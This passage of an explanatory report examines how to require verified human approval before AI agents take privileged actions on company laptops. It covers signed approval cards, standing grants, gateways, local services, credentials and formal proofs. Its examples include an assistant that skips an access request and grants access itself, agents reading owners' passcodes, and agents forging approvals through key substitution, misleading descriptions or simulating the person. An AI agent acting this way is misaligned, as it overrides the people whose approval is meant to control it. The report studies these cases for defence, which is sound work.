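- P5, non-repudiation: an outsider who has only Dana's public key can confirm that her device signed this digest for this approval.
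- P6, scope integrity: a standing grant covers only actions that match what the approver accepted, within the limits she signed.
- P7, flood resistance: the agent can't obtain an approval by sending large numbers of requests.

P5 concerns only Dana's device. Her public key could settle a dispute over whether her phone signed h, but whether she knowingly approved the change also depends on whether the approval page showed it to her accurately.

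P7 can be met to varying degrees. ASU's standard settings allow one waiting card per session and three per user, merge identical requests, and lock out a requester after three denials. These limits give an attacker fewer chances. The other properties are closer to all-or-nothing, and the paper proves several of them in a formal model of the protocol.

### Dynamic linking and what the signer sees

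Dynamic linking is the legal name for the European payment rule that ties a code to one amount and one payee, set out in Article 5 of the 2018 regulation, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*. The regulation does not require a particular technology. A recital in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018) lists one-time passwords and digital signatures among the acceptable ways to generate a code, as long as they meet the security requirements.

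Approving a repair differs from approving a payment in two ways. Under the regulation, the payer has already specified the amount and the payee, so she can check the screen against what she intended. Dana may know nothing about the repair until the card arrives, so she has to work out from the card, and perhaps the ticket, whether the action makes sense. The card also has more details to show. The amount and the payee matter most in a payment, but a change to a laptop may depend on the setting, the machine, the duration and the person who asked.

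For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total amount and the payees. Someone seeking guidance from the European Banking Authority (EBA) pointed out that one file might contain thousands of account numbers. A digest can cover thousands of laptops as easily as one, but Dana can't read thousands of lines on a phone. A short card might work better for her if it gave the number of laptops, flagged any unusual ones and let her open the full list.

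The signer's ability to judge the action depends on an older principle from digital signatures, "what you see is what you sign". The principle fails whenever the party that controls the display would gain from a mismatch between what is shown and what is signed. The usual remedy is a trusted path, meaning that only trusted software handles the content on its way from the record to the signer. With agents, the untrusted party often controls the chat window or terminal where the approval request appears.

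ASU moves the question to the gateway's page, so the company has to trust that page. If somebody corrupted it, it could show one action while Dana signed another. Schrock calls this kind of attack the gravest risk in the protocol and proposes stricter measures for high-value actions. The company can include the card's template in the policy digest that approvers sign, so that nobody can quietly change the layout. It can also show the main details on a second screen that a different system controls. This would be excessive for one laptop but more reasonable for an action that would affect every laptop in the company.

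### Other designs for approval

Microsoft's design is close to ASU. It is part of the Agent Governance Toolkit, which Microsoft (2026) presents as a layer of fixed policy enforcement for agents, and is specified in Architecture Decision Record 0030 (ADR 0030). According to Kodathala and colleagues, the design hashes the complete action in canonical form, uses each approval once, refuses the action if validation fails, and does not accept a model's output as a human approval. They add that the approver does not sign the action, and that the card and the limits on floods are left to whoever installs the system. A company that trusts its own approval database may not need the approver's signature. Its absence becomes a weakness if Dana later denies having approved something, because the evidence is then a record that the company itself kept.

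Another route uses sign-in standards that identity providers already support. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021), a standard known as CIBA, describes how an application, such as the software behind the IT support agent, can ask an identity provider to contact a user on a separate device. The application identifies Dana, the provider prompts her on her phone, and if she agrees, the application receives an access token. The request can include a short message that appears on both devices so that she can check that they match. It can also include a secret code known only to the user, without which the provider won't send her a prompt. The code would be a useful defence against floods of prompts, but Dana would have to give it to the software that might misuse it.

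CIBA's short message contains little detail about the action. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) adds a structured description, which for a payment might contain the amount, the currency and the recipient's account. The server must refuse a description with an unknown type or unknown fields, much as ASU refuses unknown arguments. For the repair, the description could specify LT-0417, the encryption setting and the one-hour limit.

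Together, the two standards can provide approval of a specific action on a separate device, but they produce an access token, not Dana's signature over the details. Kodathala and colleagues note that the details come from the application that makes the request, so the management console must check that the action matches them. The console must also enforce single use, because a token that lasts an hour, like the one in Lodderstedt and colleagues' example, could otherwise authorise the same change many times. The specification has no standard method for comparing two descriptions, because the meaning of the fields varies between systems. ASU avoids most of this problem by requiring an exact match.

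Some designs collect the signature before the agent knows exactly what it will do. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets users sign before or after that point. They can sign a mandate for a particular shopping cart after seeing it on a trusted screen, or sign an open mandate that lets the agent buy later within set limits. AP2 covers only payments, but the same choice applies to agents that operate laptops.

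*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) applies advance mandates to any tool an agent can call. A manager signs a document that lists the permitted tools, the allowed values of their arguments, the hours of operation and any quotas. Each permission also specifies whether the agent may act automatically, must wait for a person's confirmation, or may not act at all. A mandate for the IT support agent might let it restart any laptop during office hours and require confirmation before it turns off encryption. Anything the mandate doesn't mention is forbidden. If one agent passes part of its authority to another, the second agent's mandate can only be narrower.

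The signature on a mandate shows who allowed a type of action to run unattended, which helps when an auditor asks why nobody reviewed a particular action. It doesn't show that anyone considered this particular laptop. Mandato is still being built, and Racioppi offers a plan for evaluating it but no results. A company could sensibly use a mandate to set the boundaries and an ASU-style signature for each action in the "confirmation" class.

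### When a standing grant makes sense

ASU allows limited advance permission. When Dana approves a card, she can tick a box to allow similar actions later. The gateway writes the standing grant from the descriptor she has just approved, and its digest goes into the challenge she signs. Every argument stays fixed except for capped amounts and free text of limited length. The grant applies to one tool in one session and has an expiry time and a maximum number of uses.

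Suppose the technician needs to restart LT-0417 five times, with encryption off for ten minutes each time. Dana can approve a single grant for five such changes to this laptop before five o'clock, instead of reviewing five nearly identical cards. She judges the purpose once and would learn nothing new from the other four cards.

A grant for "any laptop under repair" is risky because the agent may be able to influence which laptops count as under repair. ASU never leaves recipients, accounts or file paths open in a grant, and a company should treat laptop names the same way. If the technician has twenty laptops to repair, Dana can approve a single descriptor that lists all twenty.

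The main danger of a grant is that one mistaken approval covers many actions. Suppose a compromised agent tries to make twenty harmful changes, and Dana mistakenly approves 5% of harmful cards. If the agent sends a separate card for each change, one is approved on average. The average is the same if it sends one card for a grant covering all twenty, but then there is a 5% chance that every change is approved.

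A lockout after three denials makes the comparison much less even. With separate cards, the agent gets an average of about 0.16 harmful changes approved before the third denial. If it asks for the grant instead, it has three chances, and the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, which gives an average of almost three harmful changes. Approval fatigue would have to raise Dana's error rate on the separate cards from 5% to nearly 50% for them to allow as many.

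These figures assume that she reads both kinds of card equally well and that her mistakes are independent. She may well read a grant more carefully, and ASU's standard policy requires a new card once a user's changes pass five in ten minutes, regardless of any grants. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, the option of a grant helped an attentive approver and hurt a careless one. A grant is therefore a good choice for repeated work that is easy to reverse and that Dana can describe exactly. Separate approvals are worth the interruption when one bad action would do lasting damage.

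Grants also need a way to end early. Dana's decision may be reasonable when she signs, but an attacker may take control of the agent an hour later and use what remains of the grant without showing her another card. Racioppi lets the person who signed a mandate revoke it, and requires the enforcement point to refuse actions if its list of revocations is older than a set limit. Without that limit, an attacker who could block updates to the list could keep using a revoked mandate.

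## Enforcing the check on a company computer

A signature check protects LT-0417 only if there is no other way to turn off its encryption. Even if the gateway works perfectly, an IT support agent that also runs on the laptop with administrator rights can give the command directly to the operating system, without sending a request to the gateway.

This can happen without an attacker. The Biometric Update opinion piece *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an assistant whose job was to file requests for access. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself.

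The company has to find every route to a privileged action and enforce the approval check on each one. The agent's account must be able to request the action but not perform it. Permission to perform it can belong to a remote management server or to a separate service on the endpoint.

### A remote management server

Many companies already run a management server for their laptops. Each laptop has a management client, a program with full rights over the machine that takes instructions from the server. The agent can run almost anywhere, as long as it has no administrator rights on the endpoint and no login for the server. The repair then goes as follows:

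1. The agent asks the gateway to turn off encryption on LT-0417 for an hour, and the gateway obtains and checks Dana's signed approval.
2. The gateway uses its own credential to send the command to the management server.
3. The server passes the command to the client on LT-0417, which confirms where it came from and turns off encryption.
4. An hour later, the client turns encryption back on and reports that it has done so.

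The gateway can enforce the rule only if this command can't be sent any other way. Administrators usually have logins for the management server too. If one of them leaves the console open in a browser on a computer where an agent runs, the agent may be able to use that session. The company should require the same approval for commands from administrators, or at least keep their sessions off any computer that runs an agent.

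An attacker who controls the agent's account can ask for anything, under any pretext. They can also do whatever the policy allows without approval, use up any standing grant, and read whatever the agent can read, which might include a list of laptops that lack security updates. They would still need Dana's signature to turn off encryption on LT-0417. But someone who broke into the gateway or the management server could change every laptop in the company, so both need much stronger protection than a single laptop does.

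### A privileged service on the endpoint

A gateway can protect a remote system by withholding the login. It can't protect files or settings on the laptop where the agent runs this way, because the operating system allows or blocks changes to them based on the program's account, and no message has to cross the network. A check inside the runtime isn't enough either, because the runtime and the agent's commands normally share an account. The agent could rewrite the runtime's settings or start a second program that bypasses the check. Protecting local resources therefore requires a service that runs under a different account, with the operating system keeping the service and the agent separate.

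1. The company gives the agent a standard account without administrator rights, and installs a small service under a system account. The agent can't alter the service's program, settings or records.
2. The agent sends its request over a local channel. The operating system identifies the account at the other end, so the service doesn't have to take the agent's word for it.
3. The service writes the action descriptor, adds a new nonce, and signs both with a key that belongs to the laptop. A separate approval server turns this record into a card on Dana's phone, because the agent may be able to influence what the laptop's own screen shows.
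4. Dana signs. Her approval can come back by any route, even through the agent, since any alteration would make the signature check fail.
5. The service checks the approval, marks it as used, turns off encryption and sends a log entry to another computer.

The service should offer a short list of specific operations, such as turning off encryption for up to an hour, and never a general option to run a command as administrator. It must also act on the same object it checked. If a request names a file, and the agent can replace that file after Dana approves the request but before the service opens it, the service can end up using a file Dana never approved.

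| | Remote management server | Local privileged service |
|---|---|---|
| Power to make the change | The gateway's credential for the management server | The service's own rights on the laptop |
| Approvers' public keys | The company directory, which the gateway reads | A copy of the directory on the laptop, with the company's signature |
| Decision point | The gateway | The service, or a central policy server whose signed answers the service checks |
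| Enforcement point | The gateway | The service |

In both arrangements, Dana's private key stays on her phone, and the agent's credential only lets it make requests.

An attacker who controls the agent's account on the laptop can still do anything a standard user can, such as deleting that account's files or sending them elsewhere. If the agent shares an employee's account, those files include her documents, and the attacker may also be able to use the websites she is signed in to. Giving the agent a separate account removes most of this exposure. The arrangement fails if a flaw in the operating system or the service gives the attacker administrator rights, or if an employee with those rights switches the service off.

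Project Navi, a company that responded to NIST's concept paper on agent identity, proposes dividing the work further for agents that write software. Its design puts an untrusted agent, a hardened broker and a privileged runner in three separate containers. One benefit of such a split is that the component that reads the agent's requests does not need the power to carry them out.

### The agent's identity and credentials

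The gateway or service must identify which agent is making a request so that it can apply the right policy and stop one agent without stopping them all. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, advises developers to give each agent its own cryptographic keys or certificates. The company keeps a registry of agents, regularly compares it with the agents that are running, and denies access to any that isn't listed.

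A separate identity doesn't help much if the agent's credential is easy to steal. NIST warns that many agents carry long-lived API keys or bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them, and that people often leave these unprotected in configuration files and logs. One remedy is to issue tokens that work only with a private key held by the rightful owner. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting such tokens from misuse.

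Suppose the IT support agent's token lasts ten minutes and works only with a key in the laptop's security chip. A thief who copies the token can't use it on another computer. But an attacker who controls the agent on that laptop can make the chip use the key, as the agent does, and obtain a new token every ten minutes. Short-lived credentials therefore protect much less against takeover than against theft. For high-impact actions, the agencies recommend issuing credentials only when needed and requiring a fresh cryptographic proof of identity before every privileged call.

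Credentials that an agent finds are harder to control than those it is given. NIST notes that an agent may find an orphaned credential, one that nobody manages any more, and use it to gain more access. A technician's old administrator password in a script on LT-0417 would let the agent bypass both arrangements. The company should search the endpoint for such credentials before installing an agent. It should also avoid the shortcut of letting the agent inherit an employee's access. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said at the October panel covered by MeriTalk that he would not want to give an agent his own privileges or roles.

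### Allow-lists, sandboxes and network limits

The six agencies describe an agent that installs security patches and has broad permission to write files on company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch to every endpoint and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to delete the logs, even though the insider doesn't belong to the privileged IT group. If the agent had been limited to a local service that could install patches but had no operation for deleting logs, it could not have deleted them, however it interpreted the request. The agencies also advise companies to deny agents write access to logs and to hold any request to delete them until a person approves it.

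An application allow-list lets the operating system run only approved programs, so the agent cannot run a new tool it has downloaded. If the list includes a general-purpose interpreter, however, the agent can write its own script and run it through the interpreter. Support agents often need such interpreters, so the company has to restrict which scripts the interpreters accept or rely on other limits.

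A sandbox limits which files, devices and commands a program can use. NIST suggests running a local agent in a tightly controlled container, where it can execute code without touching the rest of the laptop. This suits an agent that writes documents better than one that repairs laptops, because a repair usually requires access to settings that a sandbox blocks. The IT support agent's model and scripts can still run in the sandbox and send requests to the privileged service outside it.

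If network limits let the agent's computer connect to the gateway but not to the management console, even a stolen console password is useless from that computer. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, three US agencies recommended in October 2026 that operators send agents' traffic through a monitored gateway with a strict list of permitted destinations. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, but their assumption that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations is prudent for a company laptop too. A list of destinations can't stop an agent from sending confidential data to a permitted site.

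### Products that companies can already buy

Commercial products provide parts of both arrangements. Microsoft Intune, a management server for laptops and phones, has a feature called Multi Admin Approval. According to Microsoft's documentation, a company can use it to require a second administrator's approval before certain types of change, such as deploying a script or wiping a device, take effect. This puts the check in the right place for the first arrangement. But the approver records her decision in the console instead of signing a digest of the action with her own key, so the evidence of her approval is Microsoft's record.

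Intune's Endpoint Privilege Management is closer to the second arrangement. As Microsoft describes it, employees work without administrator rights, and a component on the laptop runs particular programs with higher rights under the company's rules. A rule can identify a program by a digest of its file and can require support staff to approve the program before it runs. Approving a program is broader than approving one change. If the program is a general settings tool, it may be able to change much more than the approver had in mind.

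Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, comes with an optional sandbox for the commands it runs. According to Anthropic's documentation, the operating system enforces the limits on those commands and any programs they start, and network traffic goes through a proxy outside the sandbox. The agent can ask the user for permission to run a command outside the sandbox, though an administrator can disable this option.

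These descriptions come from the products' makers, so a company should test on its own laptops whether an agent can reach the same setting another way, such as through the management server's programming interface instead of its console.

### Offline laptops and unreachable approvers

The six agencies' guidance has no advice on offline laptops or emergency access, so companies have to work these cases out for themselves.

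When commands come from a remote management server, an offline laptop can't receive them until it reconnects, and by then the approval may have expired. If Dana approves a change on Friday with a fifteen-minute limit and the laptop reconnects on Monday, the client should refuse the command. The command therefore has to include the expiry time, and the client has to check it when it executes the command.

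A local service can check approval for a repair while the laptop is offline, if Dana is at the bench and her phone has a connection. The laptop displays its signed descriptor and nonce as a QR code, which Dana scans. The approval server shows her the card, confirms that she still has the required role, and adds its own signature to hers. Her phone then displays both signatures as a second code for the laptop's camera. The laptop doesn't need an up-to-date directory, because the server has just checked Dana's role. It doesn't need the correct time either. Nobody could have signed the nonce before the laptop generated it, so the service can start a timer at that point and refuse any approval that takes longer than fifteen minutes.

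If Dana's phone is offline too, the service has to rely on its stored copy of the directory. If that copy can be up to 24 hours old, a key the company revoked this morning could still work on this laptop until tomorrow. That delay may be acceptable for restarting a print service, but hardly for turning off encryption.

If the laptop is online but the approver is asleep, the request should pass to the next eligible person on a list the company keeps. Silence should never count as consent. SpruceID, an identity company, suggests making each request understandable later and out of context, which would help a deputy who knows nothing about the repair. SpruceID also allows another authorised agent to grant such requests. That may be reasonable for minor permissions, but it wouldn't count as human approval.

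### Emergencies, outages and revocation

Suppose that malicious software is spreading through the company on a Sunday, the sign-in service is down, and staff need to change settings on hundreds of laptops. The company can prepare by locking two emergency signing keys in a safe, under the control of two different people, and installing the matching public keys on the gateway and the laptops in advance. An emergency approval would need both signatures, cover a short list of actions, expire quickly and alert the security team. The agent must have no way to declare an emergency, because a message claiming one is as easy to write as the message about Dana. In many cases, it would be simpler for an administrator to make the change by hand from a protected account.

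When the decision point stops working, the enforcement point can either block all actions that need a decision (failing closed) or allow them all (failing open). Failing open would give an attacker a reason to disable the decision point. The agencies advise that systems fail safe by default, with agents stopping and referring uncertain cases to people. Failing closed means losing some work. A policy service that is available 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and during those hours the technician can't begin a repair that needs approval.

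The step that restores protection should not fail closed. If encryption on LT-0417 is turned off for an hour and the network fails after forty minutes, the laptop should still turn encryption back on when the hour ends. The client or local service therefore needs its own timer and should not need further permission to return to the safe setting.

Some systems keep working during outages by reusing stored decisions. The agencies describe a customer-support agent that keeps using stored permissions after an attacker compromises one of its components. This lets the attacker reach account-management functions that should have required a new check for each request. An unused approval from Dana is safer to keep during an outage than a general "allow", because it works once, for one action, and soon expires.

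Revoking an agent's access also has to involve more than disabling its login. Felipe Fernandez of Fortinet Federal told the same October panel that staff responsible for an agent need a "kill switch". If this only closes the agent's chat window, any script the agent has scheduled will still run. The company should first block the agent at the gateway and the local service, then cancel its unused approvals, standing grants and queued commands, and finally stop its running programs and scheduled tasks. Ten-minute tokens help because a system that misses the revocation will accept the old token for ten minutes at most.

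### What official bodies advise

The six agencies published their guidance on 1 May 2026, according to a bulletin from CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency. They want a central decision point to verify identity and authority for each request while the agent runs. They also want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. Their examples include system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records.

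The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend cryptographic signing for authorised commands. But they treat signing and human approval as separate measures, and don't ask for the approver's own signature on the action. A company could follow the guidance with an approval button and a server that signs commands, and still have no proof that Dana pressed the button.

Their broadest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out any agent that can turn off disk encryption, even one that needs a signature to do so. An agent that can only propose the change fits the advice better, though a mistaken approval would still expose the laptop. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended a more gradual approach in a follow-up on agents in cyber defence. It advised organisations to begin with lower-risk uses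 before expanding an agent's privileges, and to keep human approval for high-impact actions.

In its August post on agent identity, NIST warns about approval fatigue and mentions approved "flight plans" for an agent's actions as one way to interrupt people less often. It also warns about a feature of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, that lets an agent ask the user for more information partway through a task. An agent could use this to ask for a password and then act as the user, so approvers should never enter a PIN or password in anything the agent displays.

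NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is working on more detailed guidance. NIST's Ryan Galluzzo said at a conference that the centre's February concept paper drew about 650 emailed responses (Biometric Update, *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*). He added that standards are normally much more mature when the centre starts a project like this. Most of the community wants to adapt existing standards, while a smaller group wants to start afresh.

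In October, Booth and three colleagues set out ten principles for the project in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for minimal, temporary and revocable access, human involvement when the stakes rise, and a record of actions that the agent can't alter. They also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, as both arrangements for the laptop are meant to do. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't satisfy every principle.

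The centre plans demonstrations with commercial products, followed by a practice guide with example designs and build details. In mid-November 2026, NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the status as "Soliciting Comments". (A September executive order requires US federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", or SI.) Companies that deploy agents before the guide appears will have to design and test their own arrangement.

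## What formal proofs show about approval systems

An attacker can combine tool calls, approvals and retries in more ways than anyone could test. Kodathala and colleagues therefore checked their gateway, ASU, with a program that searches for attacks by logical deduction and can sometimes prove that none exists. The proof concerns a simplified model of the gateway, so its value depends on how realistic the model's assumptions are.

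### Symbolic proofs

In a symbolic proof, messages are expressions instead of strings of bits. Dana's signature on a digest h is the expression sign(h, k), where k is her private key, and nobody can produce it without k. The attacker controls the network and can read, copy or drop messages, but can create new ones only by following rules like this one. This assumes that the attacker can't guess a key or break an elliptic curve.

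The 2017 tutorial *Formal Models and Techniques for Analyzing Security Protocols* traces the approach to work by Dolev and Yao in 1981 and notes that researchers have discovered many flaws in protocols without breaking the cryptography. For example, an attacker can present a genuine approval twice without forging anything.

The researcher writes a lemma, a precise claim such as "no approval leads to two executions", and a program searches for a sequence of steps that violates it. For ASU, that program is the Tamarin Prover. It assumes the lemma is false and works out what must have happened as a result. For example, if two actions ran under one approval number, the gateway must have found the same approval unused twice, which its rules forbid. If every possibility ends in a contradiction, the lemma holds for any number of sessions running at once. If Tamarin finds an attack, it returns the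 steps. According to its manual, a search may never finish, because no algorithm can settle every problem of this kind.

Formal analysis tools are good at catching mistakes that can't be seen in any single message. In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied four protocols, including Google's AP2, and concluded that checking messages one at a time isn't enough, because the authorisation, the payment and the service must stay consistent across all parties and stages. In the laptop repair example, the card, the signature and the final command could each be valid and still refer to different machines.

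### What Tamarin proved about ASU

In the ASU model, the agent is the attacker. It chooses every tool call and every explanation, sees everything the gateway returns and every signature the phone makes, and can send the gateway any message it can construct. Kodathala and colleagues wrote 53 lemmas about seven designs: ASU, four weaker forms of approval, a copy of ASU without the single-use rule, and a version with a shared secret key instead of the passkey.

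All 53 lemmas gave the expected result in about three minutes. Many were expected to fail, so the results don't amount to 53 guarantees. Tamarin found the expected attacks on the weaker designs. It also confirmed that ASU can complete an ordinary approval, which matters because a gateway that never ran anything would satisfy most of the safety lemmas.

The guarantees for ASU rest on three hypotheses:

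- The person decides from the trusted part of the card and ignores the agent's explanation.
- Enrolment is closed, so only the person who holds the device can register the first key in her name.
- The approval page is honest, meaning that it shows the card for the same action that the phone is about to sign.

Some guarantees need all three and others need none.

| Guarantee in the model | Decides from the trusted card | Closed enrolment | Honest page |
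|---|---|---|---|
| Every action that runs is one the person approved | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| Every action that runs is one her device signed | Not needed | Assumed | Not needed |
| An outsider with her public key accepts only what her device signed | Not needed | Assumed | Not needed |
| Each approval leads to at most one execution | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| A standing grant covers only the tool and target she approved, up to the amount she approved | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
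| Nobody can use a grant more often than its limit | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

Single use needs no hypothesis about Dana or her phone because the gateway enforces it alone.

Kodathala and colleagues then removed the hypotheses one at a time and ran the same lemmas again. Without the first hypothesis, the agent describes a payment of 500 to an attacker as a payment of 5 to Alice, and the person believes the description, but the signature still covers the real payment.

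If enrolment isn't closed, the agent can register a key in Dana's name and use it to approve its own requests. This does the most damage because every later signature check passes and the records all name Dana. Only the limits on how often an approval or a grant can be used still hold.

If the page does not display actions accurately, the guarantees about what the phone signed still hold, but the signature does not prove that Dana saw the signed action. A company should therefore keep both the signature and evidence of what the page displayed.

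The failures of the weaker designs show what each part of ASU contributes. If the agent writes the card, the device still signs the real action, but the person may have approved something else. Removing the single-use rule allows an approval to be reused but breaks nothing else. Replacing the passkey with a shared secret key breaks only the outsider's check, because anyone who can verify a code made with that key could also have created it.

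The model is simpler than a working gateway in ways that matter to a company. Leaving out the nonce is safe because it only gives the attacker more chances to reuse a signature. But the model also has no clock, so it doesn't show that the gateway would reject an unused approval that Dana signed last month. It doesn't cover the free text that a standing grant may leave open. And because ASU serves a single owner, the proof doesn't extend to the staff roles and second approvers that a company would add.

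### Approval through a computer the agent controls

ASU relies on a phone that the agent can't reach. In *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) ask whether an approval system could work without such a phone. They call human approval "inalienable" if an agent can't take it over even when the agent controls the computer the person is using. They were motivated partly by an experiment in which agents with access to an inbox read passcodes meant for their owners.

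Their model has a person, a computer that the agent fully controls, and a service that carries out approved actions. A protocol should have two properties:

- Completeness: if everyone follows the protocol and the person approves a message, the service accepts the approval.
- Approval-binding: whatever the agent does, the service never accepts an approval for a message unless the person was shown that message and approved it.

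A service can be complete by accepting everything, or approval-binding by rejecting everything. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that no protocol has both properties if the person can reach the service only through the agent's computer.

Suppose Dana has only her laptop, and the agent controls it. The agent runs a simulation of Dana following the protocol. It sends the simulation everything that should have appeared on her screen, makes it answer yes, and passes its replies to the service. The service receives exactly what it would have received if Dana had approved. Completeness requires it to accept in that case, so it accepts here too, although she saw nothing. (The two identically worded support tickets posed the same problem for a model.)

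Stronger cryptography doesn't help, because the service has no way to verify which public key is Dana's. The proof holds even if she can compute signatures in her head. The parties in the model also start with no shared secrets, and the agent would see any password she set up through the laptop. Agreeing on a password with the company in person would already use a channel outside the agent's control, and that password would protect only the first approval, since the agent could read it once she typed it.

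### Why a trusted device must vouch for its key

The protocol therefore needs something the agent doesn't control, such as a phone, a hardware token or an enrolment office. Breckenridge and colleagues call this a trusted entity and prove that it isn't enough without a protected link to the person and another to the service.

For the link between Dana and the device, it is enough that either the device can show her something the agent can't read or she can send the device something the agent can't forge. With a private screen, the device could display the action and a fresh code, which Dana would type into the laptop if she agrees. The agent sees the code only after she has approved, and the code works only for that action. A fingerprint sensor also works if the device has a screen she can trust, because her touch then applies to the action on that screen.

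The link between the device and the service must also let either the service send the device a secret or the device send the service something that the agent can't forge. If either link lacks both kinds of protection, the agent can simulate whatever is on the other side, much as it simulated Dana. If each link has at least one kind, a complete and approval-binding protocol exists, and the paper constructs one.

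The second link can fail even if the device works properly. Suppose Dana's new phone generates a key pair and sends the public key to the company through her laptop. If the agent replaces that key with its own public key, the company will accept the agent's signatures as Dana's.

Attestation solves this with a statement, signed by a key that traces back to the manufacturer, that the key pair was generated inside a genuine device. The agent can't produce such a statement for a key it made in software, so the company rejects the substitute. Attestation does not identify the device's owner, though. The agent could in principle present a genuine phone that belongs to somebody else, so the company still has to confirm that the phone is Dana's. Breckenridge and colleagues leave that step outside their model.

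Many familiar approval methods fail at least one of the two conditions. A security key without a screen can attest to its key, but Dana has to read what she is approving on the laptop, and her touch may authorise something else. Apps that generate six-digit codes fail both conditions, because a code isn't tied to any action and the secret behind it usually appears on the computer during set-up. Apps that ask the user to approve a notification come closer, but the service gets no evidence of where the key came from. Apart from a phone app they built themselves, the only qualifying devices Breckenridge and colleagues found were hardware tokens and wallets with their own screens, and the wallets would need a purpose-built app.

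### Countersign and the person who delegates

If Dana is tired of answering cards, she might also copy her signing key into the agent's files and let it approve on her behalf. Breckenridge and colleagues call protection weak if it guards only against the agent, and strong if it also guards against a person who tries to delegate approval.

The difference matters for accountability because if Dana can copy her key, she can later blame the agent for any approval, and the company can't disprove it. Strong protection therefore requires the attestation to show that nobody, including the owner, can extract the key. The same model of hardware wallet can provide either level. A key derived from the owner's recovery phrase gives only weak protection, because she can use the phrase to recreate the key on another device, while a key that never leaves the chip gives strong protection.

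The Countersign prototype is designed to give strong protection on ordinary Android phones and iPhones. Its core is about 800 lines of code for the service and about 150 for each app. At enrolment, the app creates a signing key in the phone's secure hardware and sends the public key to the service, with evidence from Google or Apple that the app is genuine. To request an approval, the service sends the action to the app, which displays it and asks for a fingerprint or face check. The app then uses the key to sign the exact text on the screen.

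On Android, the secure hardware blocks use of the key without the fingerprint or face check. The attestation records this requirement and also covers the operating system. The app blocks other apps from drawing over the approval screen. On iPhones, the service has to rely on the app's report that the key requires the check, and it can't detect whether somebody has tampered with the operating system.

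Countersign also depends on the operating system to display the right text. Android had a feature called Protected Confirmation, in which secure hardware drew the message and signed what it displayed, but few developers adopted it and Google deprecated it. The evidence about a phone's security can also be out of date. Countersign requests a fresh check of an Android phone at every approval, but the check can miss an attack that happened after the phone last started. For an iPhone, the evidence dates from enrolment. The prototype has no procedure for recovering a lost key.

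Even strong protection can't stop Dana from approving every card without reading it. She could also build a machine to press the buttons, which the model excludes, or hand the phone to a colleague, which only a biometric check tied to her could prevent.

### The two models side by side

| | ASU | Inalienable approval |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent controls | Its own host, its tools and credentials, and any channel it can read or write | The whole computer between the person and the service |
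| Service | The gateway is honest and runs the action it stored | The service is honest and runs exactly what the person approved |
| Device | The phone is honest, and closed enrolment is a hypothesis | The device is honest, but its link to the service must meet a proved condition |
| Display | An honest page is a hypothesis | The link between person and device must meet a proved condition |
| Person | Honest, and decides from the trusted card | Honest, or trying to delegate to the agent |
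| Single use | Proved | Left to the service, which can add a nonce |
| Type of proof | Checked by a program | Written out by hand |

Two of ASU's hypotheses thus correspond to the two links that Breckenridge and colleagues analyse. ASU secures enrolment with a one-time token sent through a separate channel, which works like a secret that the service sends to the device. The token is a reasonable substitute for attestation if the agent can't read that channel and the company trusts Dana not to share her key. ASU's proof covers more of what happens after approval than Breckenridge and colleagues' analysis does, including repeated use and standing grants.

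Both models assume that the agent doesn't control the approver's phone, but a company could easily violate this assumption. If the console that manages laptops also manages staff phones, an IT support agent might be able to install an app on Dana's phone or reset it. The company should keep approvers' phones out of the agent's reach for the same reason it keeps the agent away from the gateway. Breckenridge and colleagues list company systems as an open problem.

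### Actions that carry a proof

Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes instead that the agent attach a short cryptographic proof that its action follows the rules before anyone carries out the action. The operator first writes the policy as a logical formula, and a compiler turns the formula into arithmetic in which zero means true and any positive number means false.

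Suppose a rule requires the laptop's number d to be 417 and the duration t to be 60 minutes. The arithmetic version is

(d − 417)² + (t − 60)² = 0

Neither square can be negative, so the sum is zero only if both conditions hold. For "or", the compiler multiplies the terms instead, because a product is zero if either factor is zero.

The agent, or a program working for it, then produces a proof that the equations for the full policy have a solution. The certificate contains this proof, the action, the version of the policy and the settings needed to check the proof. The receiving system checks the proof and rejects the action if it fails, without trusting the agent or repeating its calculations. The proof can also hide private data, so a company could show that a laptop is on a confidential repair list without revealing the list. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI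 agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) presents a similar small prototype that ties a proof to a particular agent, request, context and policy.

Unlike an approval, a certificate like this doesn't require anyone to agree to the action. If the policy lets the agent turn off encryption on any laptop with an open repair ticket, the agent can obtain a valid certificate for each of those laptops without asking Dana. If Dana is asked and the technician sounds confused about which laptop he has, she can refuse the change even though it satisfies every rule.

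A policy can include human approval as one of its conditions. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy checker written in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify mathematical proofs. The paper proves that the checker allows an action only if the written policy does. Where the policy requires confirmation from a user, that confirmation covers one exact proposal, works once, and is tied to a particular version of the data behind the decision. This could help when the reason for an approval no longer applies. For example, if the data included a repair ticket, closing the ticket would invalidate the approval.

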